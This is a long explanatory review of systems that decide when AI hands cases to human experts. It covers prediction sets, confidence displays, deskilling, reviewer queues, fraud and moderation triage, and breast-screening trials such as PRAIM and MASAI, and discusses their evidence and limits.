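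Suppose a dermatologist choosing among seven skin conditions is right 80% of the time. A system then restricts the choice to a shorter list that contains the true condition 95% of the time. If $a$ is the dermatologist's accuracy when the true condition is on the list, overall accuracy is $0.95a$, so the list helps only if it raises $a$ above 84.2%. If $a$ is 90%, overall accuracy is 85.5%. Shortening the list makes the choice easier but leaves out the true condition more often.

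In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) asked 2,751 participants to classify images using sets of labels suggested by a model. Participants were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any label. Presumably, those who were free to leave the set did so more often when it contained the correct label than when it didn't. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found in a randomised trial that people did better with sets that grow when the model is uncertain than with sets of a fixed size.

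These results don't carry over directly to hospitals, where an experienced doctor may have good reasons to reject every option on a list. A rule against doing so would be hard to defend when the patient's history supports a different answer. Prediction sets also offer nothing new for yes-or-no questions. They have the same problems as advice and deferral, because a set with one label is ordinary advice and a set with both labels is a deferral.

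### Confidence that fits the person's own

RSNA reported that Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is. This lets them give more weight to predictions that are more likely to be right. But calibrated confidence may not be enough, because the radiologist also has an opinion, and combining the two can be confusing. In the table's made-up example, the model displays a 40% risk of disease for 100 patients and a 50% risk for another 100.

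| Displayed risk | Doctor is suspicious | Doctor is not suspicious | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 patients, 65% ill | 50 patients, 15% ill | 40% ill |
| 50% | 80 patients, 55% ill | 20 patients, 30% ill | 50% ill |

The display is perfectly calibrated. But if treatment is worthwhile only above a 60% risk, a suspicious doctor should treat patients with a displayed risk of 40% but not those with a displayed risk of 50%. No sensible doctor would guess this, because a higher displayed risk should be a stronger reason to treat.

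Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that calibrated confidence can mislead even a rational decision-maker in this way. They proposed aligning the model's confidence with the person's own, which ensures that there is always a best policy in which higher displayed confidence never calls for less trust. One way to achieve this alignment is multicalibration over groups of cases on which the person is about equally confident. In the example, the display would show suspicious doctors 65% and 55% instead of 40% and 50%.

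To calculate those figures, a hospital has to know how strongly the doctor suspected the disease before seeing the display, so these confidence displays work best when doctors record their own view first. The hospital also needs enough past cases at each level of the doctor's confidence, and these are hard to collect if the disease is rare or the hospital wants a separate display for each doctor.

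Simpler displays may provide part of the benefit. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes mammography software that sorts its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should rely on their own reading. Radiologists had a mean sensitivity of 95% with this display (the article's summary gives 93%), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The share of healthy women correctly cleared did not differ significantly. These are early conference results, and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that larger studies of readers are needed.

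Training in AI is another possible remedy, but wrong advice still misled physicians who had received it in a trial described by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Physicians who know that a model can be wrong still have to work out which of its answers are wrong.

### Losing skill through long use

People's responses may also change over months or years. If software finds most abnormalities, doctors get less practice searching for them. Their accuracy could then fall on the cases they handle alone, including those that a system defers.

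The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres began using AI to detect adenomas. Sánchez reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

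A loss of skill is a plausible explanation for the six-point fall, but the study can't prove it because doctors and patients weren't randomly assigned to AI. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' workload may have changed. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs better studies. The study also doesn't show whether the effect lasts, or whether regular practice without AI would reverse it.

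People might also learn from the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared how doctors performed on their own after training with or without AI, and found that those who had trained with it did better. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so it is weaker evidence than the Polish study. The two results are compatible, because a beginner may learn from seeing what the software marks, while an experienced doctor may stop searching as carefully.

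Deferral could affect skill differently from advice. The radiologist in the hospital example reads 200 difficult scans and none of the 800 easier ones. This may sharpen their judgment of difficult scans or weaken their sense of what an ordinary scan looks like. A hospital could find out by checking the radiologist's accuracy on archived scans of both kinds. If accuracy on the deferred scans fell below 85%, the model alone would be more accurate, even if deferral was the right choice when the hospital installed the system.

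Loss of skill also casts doubt on the most encouraging result, from the child welfare hotline. The screeners who overrode wrong scores had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who started after its introduction would also override wrong scores.

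## Scarce reviewers: costs, workloads and queues, 2021 to 2026

Even a skilled radiologist can read only so many scans in a day. If a hospital has 100 review slots for 200 deferred scans, it has to decide which 100 to review.

### The price of a slot

The expected gain from having a radiologist review a scan is the radiologist's chance of reading it correctly minus the model's. Suppose the gains on the 200 scans fall evenly from ten percentage points to zero, for a total of ten extra correct readings, as in the original example. If the hospital fills its 100 review slots at random, it gets about five extra correct readings. If it defers the 100 scans with the largest expected gains, it gets 7.5.

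The gain at the cut-off is five points here, so one more slot would add about 0.05 correct readings, and the hospital would need roughly 20 more slots to get one more scan right. The hospital should defer a scan only if its gain exceeds the cut-off. With unlimited slots the cut-off is zero, which gives the ordinary rule of assigning each scan to whoever is more likely to be right.

The model's uncertainty alone is still a poor guide to which scans a radiologist should review. A scan that the model reads correctly 85% of the time and the radiologist 95% is worth a review slot, but one at 55% and 57% isn't, even though the model is less certain about it.

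Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that a threshold of this kind is optimal for any fixed model when people can review at most a share $b$ of cases. If $\Delta(x)$ is the model's expected loss on case $x$ minus the human's, the threshold is the value of $\tau \ge 0$ that minimises

$$\tau b + E\bigl[\max(\Delta(x) - \tau,\, 0)\bigr]$$

Raising $\tau$ increases the first term at rate $b$ and lowers the second at a rate equal to the share of cases above $\tau$, so the minimum is where exactly a share $b$ of cases lies above the threshold. For the hospital, $b$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.05. The minimum is 0.0075, or the gain of 7.5 readings per 1,000 scans. If fewer than 100 of the 1,000 scans would gain from review, the threshold is zero and some slots stay empty.

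### Busy days and quiet days

Okati and colleagues' budget holds only on average. Suppose the hospital calculates its five-point threshold from past days with 1,000 scans and then gets 1,400 in a day. If the mix of scans is the same, 140 exceed the threshold and 40 have no slot. Even on days with exactly 1,000 scans, more than 100 would exceed the threshold by chance nearly half the time.

If the radiologist reads the first 100 scans above the threshold on the busy day, the gain is still 7.5 correct readings. Ranking all of the day's scans and reading the top 100 would raise the gain to 8.2, because every scan read would then have an expected gain of at least 6.4 points. On a quiet day with 700 scans, the old threshold leaves 30 slots empty, and filling them could have added about one correct reading.

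Ranking a whole day's scans means waiting until the evening. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) instead set a penalty for sending scans to the radiologist and update it after every case. If the radiologist's target share is 10%, a counter rises by 0.9 whenever they get a scan and falls by 0.1 whenever they don't, but never below zero. The penalty is this counter multiplied by a constant, so it rises when the radiologist has had too many scans recently.

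The same idea works for several readers with separate limits. Each reader has a penalty, which is subtracted from their chance of being right, and the case goes to the reader with the highest score. Suppose a senior radiologist has a 96% chance of reading a scan correctly and a penalty of eight points, a junior radiologist has a 91% chance and a penalty of two, and the model has an 85% chance and no penalty. Their scores are 88, 89 and 85, so the scan goes to the junior radiologist.

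In Wu and colleagues' tests, this method beat random assignment with the same shares on tabular, text and image data. Deliberate exploration added little, because the fixed shares already ensured that every reader kept receiving cases. Deciding on cases in batches of 100 improved results modestly further in one test, but very large batches did worse because the system learned from them too late. All the tests assumed that the correct answer arrives immediately or at the end of the batch, which rarely happens in medicine or fraud review.

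### Nine fraud analysts

Banks often use a model to flag suspicious account applications, which analysts then review. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a deferral system designed for this work. It allows for unequal error costs, a separate workload limit for each analyst and past records in which only one analyst saw each case.

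In their main setting, a missed fraud costs as much as about 17.5 false alarms, and this affects which cases are worth reviewing. Suppose an analyst misses 20% of frauds and wrongly rejects 20% of honest applicants. For an application with a 10% chance of fraud, automatic rejection has an expected cost of 0.9 false alarms and review has an expected cost of 0.53, so the analyst should review it. At a 50% chance of fraud, where the outcome is most uncertain, automatic rejection costs 0.5 and review costs 1.85, so the application should be rejected without review.

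DeCCaF trains an ordinary classifier and a second model that predicts whether a given analyst will be right about a given application. The second model takes the analyst's identity as an input, so training needs only one analyst's decision per application, and data on one analyst can improve its estimates for the others. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed for training, which is a separate constraint from the time experts have for deferred cases.

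A constraint solver then assigns a whole batch at once, maximising the estimated number of correct decisions while keeping each analyst within their limit. The table, in which each analyst has one slot, shows why this can work better than assigning cases one at a time.

| | Analyst A right | Analyst B right |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

If case 1 arrives first and goes to the better analyst, A, then case 2 has to go to B, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving case 1 to B and case 2 to A raises it to 1.80.

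Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million synthetic applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. They simulated the nine analysts, whose errors depended on the application's details and the alert model's score. Past alerts had gone to analysts at random, which left about 2,900 decisions per analyst for training. In the test, the nine analysts and the classifier each received about a tenth of the alerts.

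The comparison methods included one-vs-all, which sends each case to the analyst most likely to be right, or to the next best if that analyst is at capacity. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1. The first column is the share of honest applications that the alert model was set to flag.

| Honest applications flagged | False alarms per missed fraud | Classifier only | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
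|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%, roughly the gap between DeCCaF and one-vs-all in the table. Rejecting every flagged application always cost more than random assignment.

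The savings don't always come from predicting when analysts will be right. When a missed fraud counted as 88 false alarms, the second model ranked the analysts' decisions by their chance of being right no better than a random ordering would, so in the first row DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56% of test runs. In the fourth row it still did clearly better than random assignment, probably because it was good at choosing which alerts to leave to the classifier. The classifier's fixed share of one tenth is also artificial, since software has no such limit. The test therefore shows that DeCCaF divides a given workload well, but not how much work a bank should give its analysts.

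Alves and colleagues train the classifier separately because they consider joint training unsuitable for real use. A classifier that has specialised in the cases it keeps will do badly on the others when analysts are away. Okati and colleagues, by contrast, train their model only on the cases that people won't review. In the earlier example, where the expert read 600 patients perfectly, the specialised classifier loses its advantage only if the expert has time for fewer than 100 of them. The objection to joint training therefore matters mainly where staff shortages are severe.

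### When cases have to wait

Daily slots are a simplification, because in many jobs deferred cases join a queue and each new one delays those behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) states that a queue is stable only if human work arrives, on average, more slowly than the staff can do it. Waiting times grow long well before that limit. Suppose deferred scans arrive at random, ten an hour on average, and one radiologist spends exactly five minutes on each. The standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 12.5 minutes. With 11 scans an hour, it is 27.5 minutes. With 12 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

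A fixed penalty for each deferral does not account for the backlog. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, proved that in their model the best threshold for sending a case to a person rises with the backlog, because each additional case then delays more of the others. The threshold falls when the classifier becomes less reliable, for example after a change in the data. These two effects can conflict, because an unreliable classifier sends more cases to people and fills the queue when its own answers are worst. When arrivals and unreliability are together high enough, no threshold can control both errors and waiting times, and the only remedies are more staff or a better classifier.

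Reviewers are extremely scarce in content moderation. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer a month. Platforms typically send a post to a reviewer if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. This overloads the queue in busy periods and leaves reviewers idle in quiet ones.

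Fixed thresholds can also select the wrong posts for review. Suppose one type of post has a harm of +1 or −1 with equal probability, where negative harm means the post is worth keeping. Another type has a harm of +10 with 30% probability and −10 otherwise. The first type is exactly on the borderline, but leaving one of these posts unreviewed has an expected loss of only 0.5. The second type looks safe on average, but keeping one without review has an expected loss of 3.

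Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post for review if its expected loss without review, multiplied by a fixed weight, is at least the number of similar posts already waiting. The rule's losses exceed those of an idealised system with the same staff by an amount that grows at most with the square root of the longest time that posts stay relevant. When AI or people moderate alone, the excess can grow in direct proportion to that time. The guarantee assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

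### Learning from answers that arrive late

These rules require a good estimate of how often the model is wrong. A deployed system gets evidence about this only from the cases it defers, and only after a reviewer reaches them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a language model that answers questions. The model generates 20 answers to each question, and its confidence is the number that agree. The system has to learn how often answers at each level of confidence are right.

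The rule is to defer when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of adding a question to the queue. In the main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round. For the last question of the day, deferral costs about 0.31 if the queue is empty and 0.65 if four questions are waiting, so an answer with a 50% chance of being wrong should go to the experts only in the first case.

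A few early right answers can make the system overestimate the model's accuracy, much as a few early mistakes can make it stop asking a good expert. If answers at some level of confidence are right 60% of the time, the first five reviewed have an 8% chance of all being right, and a system that relied on this record would stop deferring such answers. Saketos and colleagues' method, KL-PBD, instead uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy. In a run of 100,000 questions, this estimate is only 6% after five right answers out of five, and 76% after 50 out of 50. The system therefore keeps sending answers to the experts when few at that level of confidence have been reviewed, unless the queue is too long.

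The guarantee limits KL-PBD's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy that knows the true accuracy at every level of confidence and faces the same queue. In the worst case, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions halve the regret per question. Regret grows only logarithmically when no accuracy is close to the point where deferring and answering are equally good. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. The guarantee does not limit the error rate, which can stay high if the experts are slow.

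It also rests on several assumptions:

- The experts are always right.
- The language model doesn't change, and questions keep coming from the same mix.
- Every waiting question costs the same, and the operator knows all the costs.
- A question's difficulty doesn't affect how long its review takes.

The test of KL-PBD used recorded answers from real language models, with the answer key in place of the experts. On 100,000 medical exam questions answered by Qwen3-4B, KL-PBD's extra cost was equivalent to 100 wrong answers. The figure was 2,237 for a version that trusted past averages, 2,579 for one that took the confidence score at face value, and over 5,000 for two methods that ignored the queue. Confidence was almost useless on these questions, since even when all 20 attempts agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time. Good calibration can save a system much of the extra cost of learning: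 on a set of mathematics problems where another model's confidence was nearly calibrated, the version that took it at face value had an extra cost of 102, compared with 298 for KL-PBD.

In a test on artificial data, raising an expert's chance of finishing a review in each round from 20% to 80% increased the share of correct answers from 77% to 96%.

### Urgent cases

Unlike the system in Saketos and colleagues' model, a hospital can choose the order in which scans are reviewed. It should put urgent scans first, because an hour's delay does far more harm to a patient with a possible stroke than to one having routine screening. A standard rule is to divide each scan's harm per minute of delay by its reading time and read the scan with the highest result first. In the example with ten scans an hour, a rare urgent scan that goes straight to the front of the queue waits about two minutes on average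 instead of 12.5, and the other patients wait only slightly longer.

In Lykouris and Weng's system, reviewers work on the type of post with the most items waiting, adjusted for how quickly they can review that type. Harmful types still tend to get priority, because the rule for sending posts to review lets longer queues build up for them. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a company divides its staff among several queues while it learns how well the staff and the software perform.

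The benefit of deferring a case also depends on what happens while it waits. On a platform, the classifier's decision applies until a reviewer changes it, so a harmful post may stay online. If people view a post evenly over 24 hours and the reviewer removes it after 20, the removal prevents only a sixth of the harm. A hospital should likewise estimate the benefit of deferral based on when the radiologist will read the scan. It could act provisionally on the model's answer for an urgent patient, but this brings back the risk that a wrong answer will mislead the doctor.

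A threshold that rises with the backlog may also be unfair. Two patients with identical scans may get different treatment because one arrived at 9 a.m. and the other at 4 p.m. A hospital could limit this by reserving some review slots for later in the day, though a few would go unused.

### A queue of only hard cases

Deferral leaves reviewers with the harder cases, which may take longer to read. Saketos and colleagues leave this possibility to future work. If the deferred scans in the example took six minutes each instead of five, ten an hour would take up all of the radiologist's time and the average wait would keep growing. Uneven reading times also lengthen the wait. If half the scans took one minute and half took nine, the average reading time would still be five minutes, but the average wait would rise from 12.5 minutes to 20.5. A hospital that plans its staffing from ordinary reading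 times is therefore likely to set its threshold too low.

Reviewers may also tire and make more errors as the backlog grows, which Wang and Rachev's model leaves out. If they do, the model's rule could send too many cases to people, because it accounts for the delay each case adds but not the extra errors.

Hard cases can also damage a reviewer's reputation. Suppose one analyst is right on 95% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and a colleague on 90% and 65%. If the better analyst gets all the hard cases and the colleague all the easy ones, the better analyst will be right 80% of the time and the colleague 90%. Alves and colleagues warn that this could unfairly harm skilled analysts, whose employers routinely evaluate them. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would also supply fresh data for retraining. Based on the value of a slot, if the hospital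 used five of its 100 daily slots for random scans, it would lose at most about one correct reading every four days, provided the radiologist's answer replaced the model's only where the radiologist was more likely to be right.

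## Trials and deployments in medicine, 2022 to 2026

Most of the evidence on how handovers work in medical practice comes from breast screening. Screening produces huge numbers of mammograms, nearly all of them normal, and in many European programmes two radiologists read each one. In Germany, if either reader is suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Software could therefore replace one reader, both or neither, and similar-sounding studies have often tested different arrangements.

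### Replaying old mammograms

The weakest evidence comes from simulations on past cases. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, ran one on mammograms from the German programme. Their model scores each examination from 0 to 1. It classifies examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and refers the rest to the radiologist.

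In the main setting, they used separate validation data to choose the lower threshold for 97% sensitivity and the upper one for 98% specificity. They then tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Examinations the model correctly called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | |
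| Model answering everything | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, set for more automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

When the model classified every case, it did worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the combination did better than the radiologist on both. The additional cancers were detected because of the upper threshold. The lower threshold can only cause missed cancers that the radiologist would have found, so the additional detections among suspicious cases had to outnumber those misses.

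The simulation assumes that the model's confident answers stand and that the radiologist would have read the remaining examinations exactly as they originally did. The experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt the second assumption when readers know what the software has done. It is some reassurance, as Leibig and colleagues note, that cancer is about as common among the deferred examinations as in the whole programme, because the model removes both the clearest normal cases and the clearest cancers.

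The data also contain only cancers that the programme had detected at screening, so the results leave out any cancer that both radiologists missed, whether or not the model would have caught it. The system replaces only one of the two readers, so another radiologist would still read every mammogram. Vara, which sells the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

### Learning when to trust a finished model

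Leibig and colleagues' thresholds depend on how the combined system performed on past cases. When few of those cases are cancers, many pairs of thresholds can look equally good. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a system built to deal with this problem. CoDoC works with any finished model that produces a score. For each past case, it needs the score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis.

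CoDoC estimates whether deferring at a given score would have helped. Suppose the model calls every score below some cut-off normal. Deferring such a case changes the result only if the clinicians would have recalled the woman. If sensitivity has weight $\lambda$ and specificity has weight $1-\lambda$, the advantage of deferring at score $z$ is

$$\lambda\, p(z, m=1 \mid y=1) - (1-\lambda)\, p(z, m=1 \mid y=0)$$

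where $m=1$ means that the clinicians recall the woman and $y=1$ that she has cancer. Above the cut-off, deferring matters only if the clinicians would have cleared her, and a matching formula applies. The system defers wherever the advantage is positive.

For example, suppose the model classifies a certain range of scores as normal, but the women in that range whom clinicians recalled make up 30 of every 1,000 women with cancer in the whole data set and 300 of every 100,000 healthy women. Deferring this range to the clinicians would raise sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.3 points. That is worthwhile unless a point of specificity is worth more than ten points of sensitivity.

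CoDoC smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cancers don't determine where deferral starts. Smoothing made almost no difference when there were plenty of past cases, but it helped on an American data set with only 26 cancers available for tuning.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. These 414 include women whose cancers screening missed, so the sensitivities are lower than in the German simulation.

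| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In these tests, a deferred case went through the full double-reading process. At the setting meant to reduce false alarms, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The abstract reports a 25% cut in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

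Dvijotham and colleagues also tried deferring to a single reader. In the version that needed the least human work, the model answered about 85% of cases alone. They describe this version as more accurate than double reading. Its specificity was slightly higher, but it found 64.4% of cancers, about three percentage points fewer than double reading.

On the American data, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the test set had only about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means detecting 29 of them.

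Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data on 23,954 people in Dhaka. Deferring some X-rays to radiologists improved specificity for three systems, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but didn't help the two most accurate ones. The researchers then let CoDoC learn up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer and gave it the unfair advantage of learning them from the test data, but it still gained almost nothing. This negative result may be the most useful one, because a hospital can run the same check on its own records before it builds a deferral system.

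Like the German simulation, CoDoC uses clinicians' past decisions to represent what they would do with deferred cases. It also relies only on the model's score for each case, so, like score thresholds in general, it cannot account for a radiologist's particular strengths.

### Germany: a tag and an alarm

PRAIM tested a later version of Leibig and colleagues' software in routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one of the two readers used the software for 260,739 of the women, and neither used it for the other 201,079.

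Leibig and colleagues had simulated deferral, in which the software decides some examinations alone. In PRAIM, it only advised radiologists. It tagged 57% of examinations as normal in their worklist, but they still read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it stepped in only after the radiologist's own reading. If the radiologist had called the examination normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

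After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

The alerts explain most of the difference. The software showed 2,233, and radiologists accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 diagnoses per 1,000 women in the AI group. Nobody knows yet how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

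The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations it tagged normal, then read the rest in their usual viewer, which had better zoom functions and made consensus conferences easier. As a result, the AI group had an unusually large share of easy cases, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the pair of readers and the software's tag.

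Without this adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, and recalls were 44.5 and 38.4. Several other ways of adjusting gave results close to the published ones, and a check with a made-up intervention found no effect, as expected. These checks make the result credible, but it still depends on having identified what drove the radiologists' choices.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. To find out whether the women benefit, researchers have to count interval cancers, which appear between a negative screening and the next scheduled one. Eisemann and colleagues left this to a follow-up after two to three years.

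### Did the tag make readers less careful?

PRAIM also allows a rough test of automation bias, because the software scored every examination but only some readers saw the result. Among examinations tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 examinations in the control group. If the tag had made no difference and the groups were otherwise alike, about 27 of these 45 cancers would be expected in the AI group, rather than 20.

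Readers who saw the "normal" tag may have overlooked a few cancers, but the numbers are small enough that chance is a plausible explanation, and the two groups had different readers. Even if the tag caused seven missed cancers, readers found far more because of the alerts.

Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged examination and 67 seconds on each of the others. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and the number of readings would have fallen by 57%.

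The saving in time would be smaller, because these examinations are the quickest to read and take up only about 45% of reading time at the recorded speeds. The calculation also counts only the cancers that a radiologist found. If the software and both readers missed a cancer in a tagged examination, it will appear only among the interval cancers.

### Sweden: one reader or two

The MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence because researchers randomly assigned women to two groups and followed them long enough to count interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

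The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the readers. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without the software.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates and the change in workload. The recall figures are from Sánchez's description of an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

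| | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | 22 | 20 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | left to follow-up | left to follow-up | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Human readings | two per examination | two per examination | 44% fewer | two per examination |

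A cut of 44% means that about 88% of the examinations had a single reader, if one ignores consensus meetings.

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than in the control group. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met this limit. The software is therefore unlikely to have raised the rate much, but the trial did not establish that it lowered it. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), but the researchers present these counts only as descriptive.

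Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even ones that would never have caused harm. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the higher detection rate alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Some were probably caught early, sparing women a later and worse diagnosis, and others may be overdiagnosis. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ, which makes early detection the more likely explanation for many of them.

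The MASAI results are very encouraging for hospitals that are short of radiologists, because they support replacing two readers with one on low-scoring examinations, provided the reader also has the software's marks. But the trial can't show what would happen with no reader, since a radiologist looked at every mammogram.

### When the model really decides alone

In both of the large prospective studies, people read every scan. The evidence for letting a model clear mammograms alone still comes from simulations: CoDoC, the PRAIM calculation and a newer study from Norway. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes the Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. Sending only high-scoring examinations for a further human reading could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In a programme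 with two readers per examination, a cut above 50% means that some examinations have no human reader.

The largest new trial, EDITH, will probably not settle the matter either. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that Britain's National Health Service has begun recruiting for the trial, which will invite nearly 700,000 women. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the cost at £10 million over three years. Software replaces the second reader at 30 sites, so one radiologist still reads each mammogram (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

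Deployment is further along for chest X-rays. Dvijotham and colleagues note that some tuberculosis programmes already use software with a fixed threshold to decide who gets a laboratory sputum test. People whose X-rays score below the threshold go home without the test, and no radiologist has to see their images. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced European certification for ChestLink, a simple form of selective prediction that reports chest X-rays without abnormalities on its own and leaves the rest to radiologists.

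| System | Does the model decide any cases alone? |
|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues' simulation | In place of one reader; the other still reads everything |
| CoDoC simulation | Yes, all cases it doesn't defer |
| PRAIM | No |
| MASAI | No, the score decides between one reader and two |
| EDITH, as Yesil describes it | No, one radiologist reads everything |
| Norwegian simulation | Yes, low-scoring examinations |
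| Software triage for tuberculosis | Yes, in some programmes |
| ChestLink | Yes, X-rays it reports as normal |

### Measuring deferral in a running system

A hospital that uses a deferral system can't tell whether the deferrals help just by comparing accuracy before and after the launch, because its patients, scanners and staff may have changed too.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats deferral like a medical treatment. Its effect on a case is the difference between the result if the expert answers and the result if the model does. Normally, only one of these results can be observed. But the model can also answer deferred cases with little extra computation, without anyone acting on its answers. If the hospital saves these answers, it can compare them directly with the radiologist's.

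In the original hospital example, the average effect of deferral is a gain of five percentage points in accuracy on the deferred scans, from 85% for the model to 90% for the radiologist. Developers usually report the gain in system accuracy, which is this effect multiplied by the share of cases deferred, or one point here. A system that rarely defers can therefore show little gain in system accuracy even if deferral greatly improves accuracy on the deferred cases.

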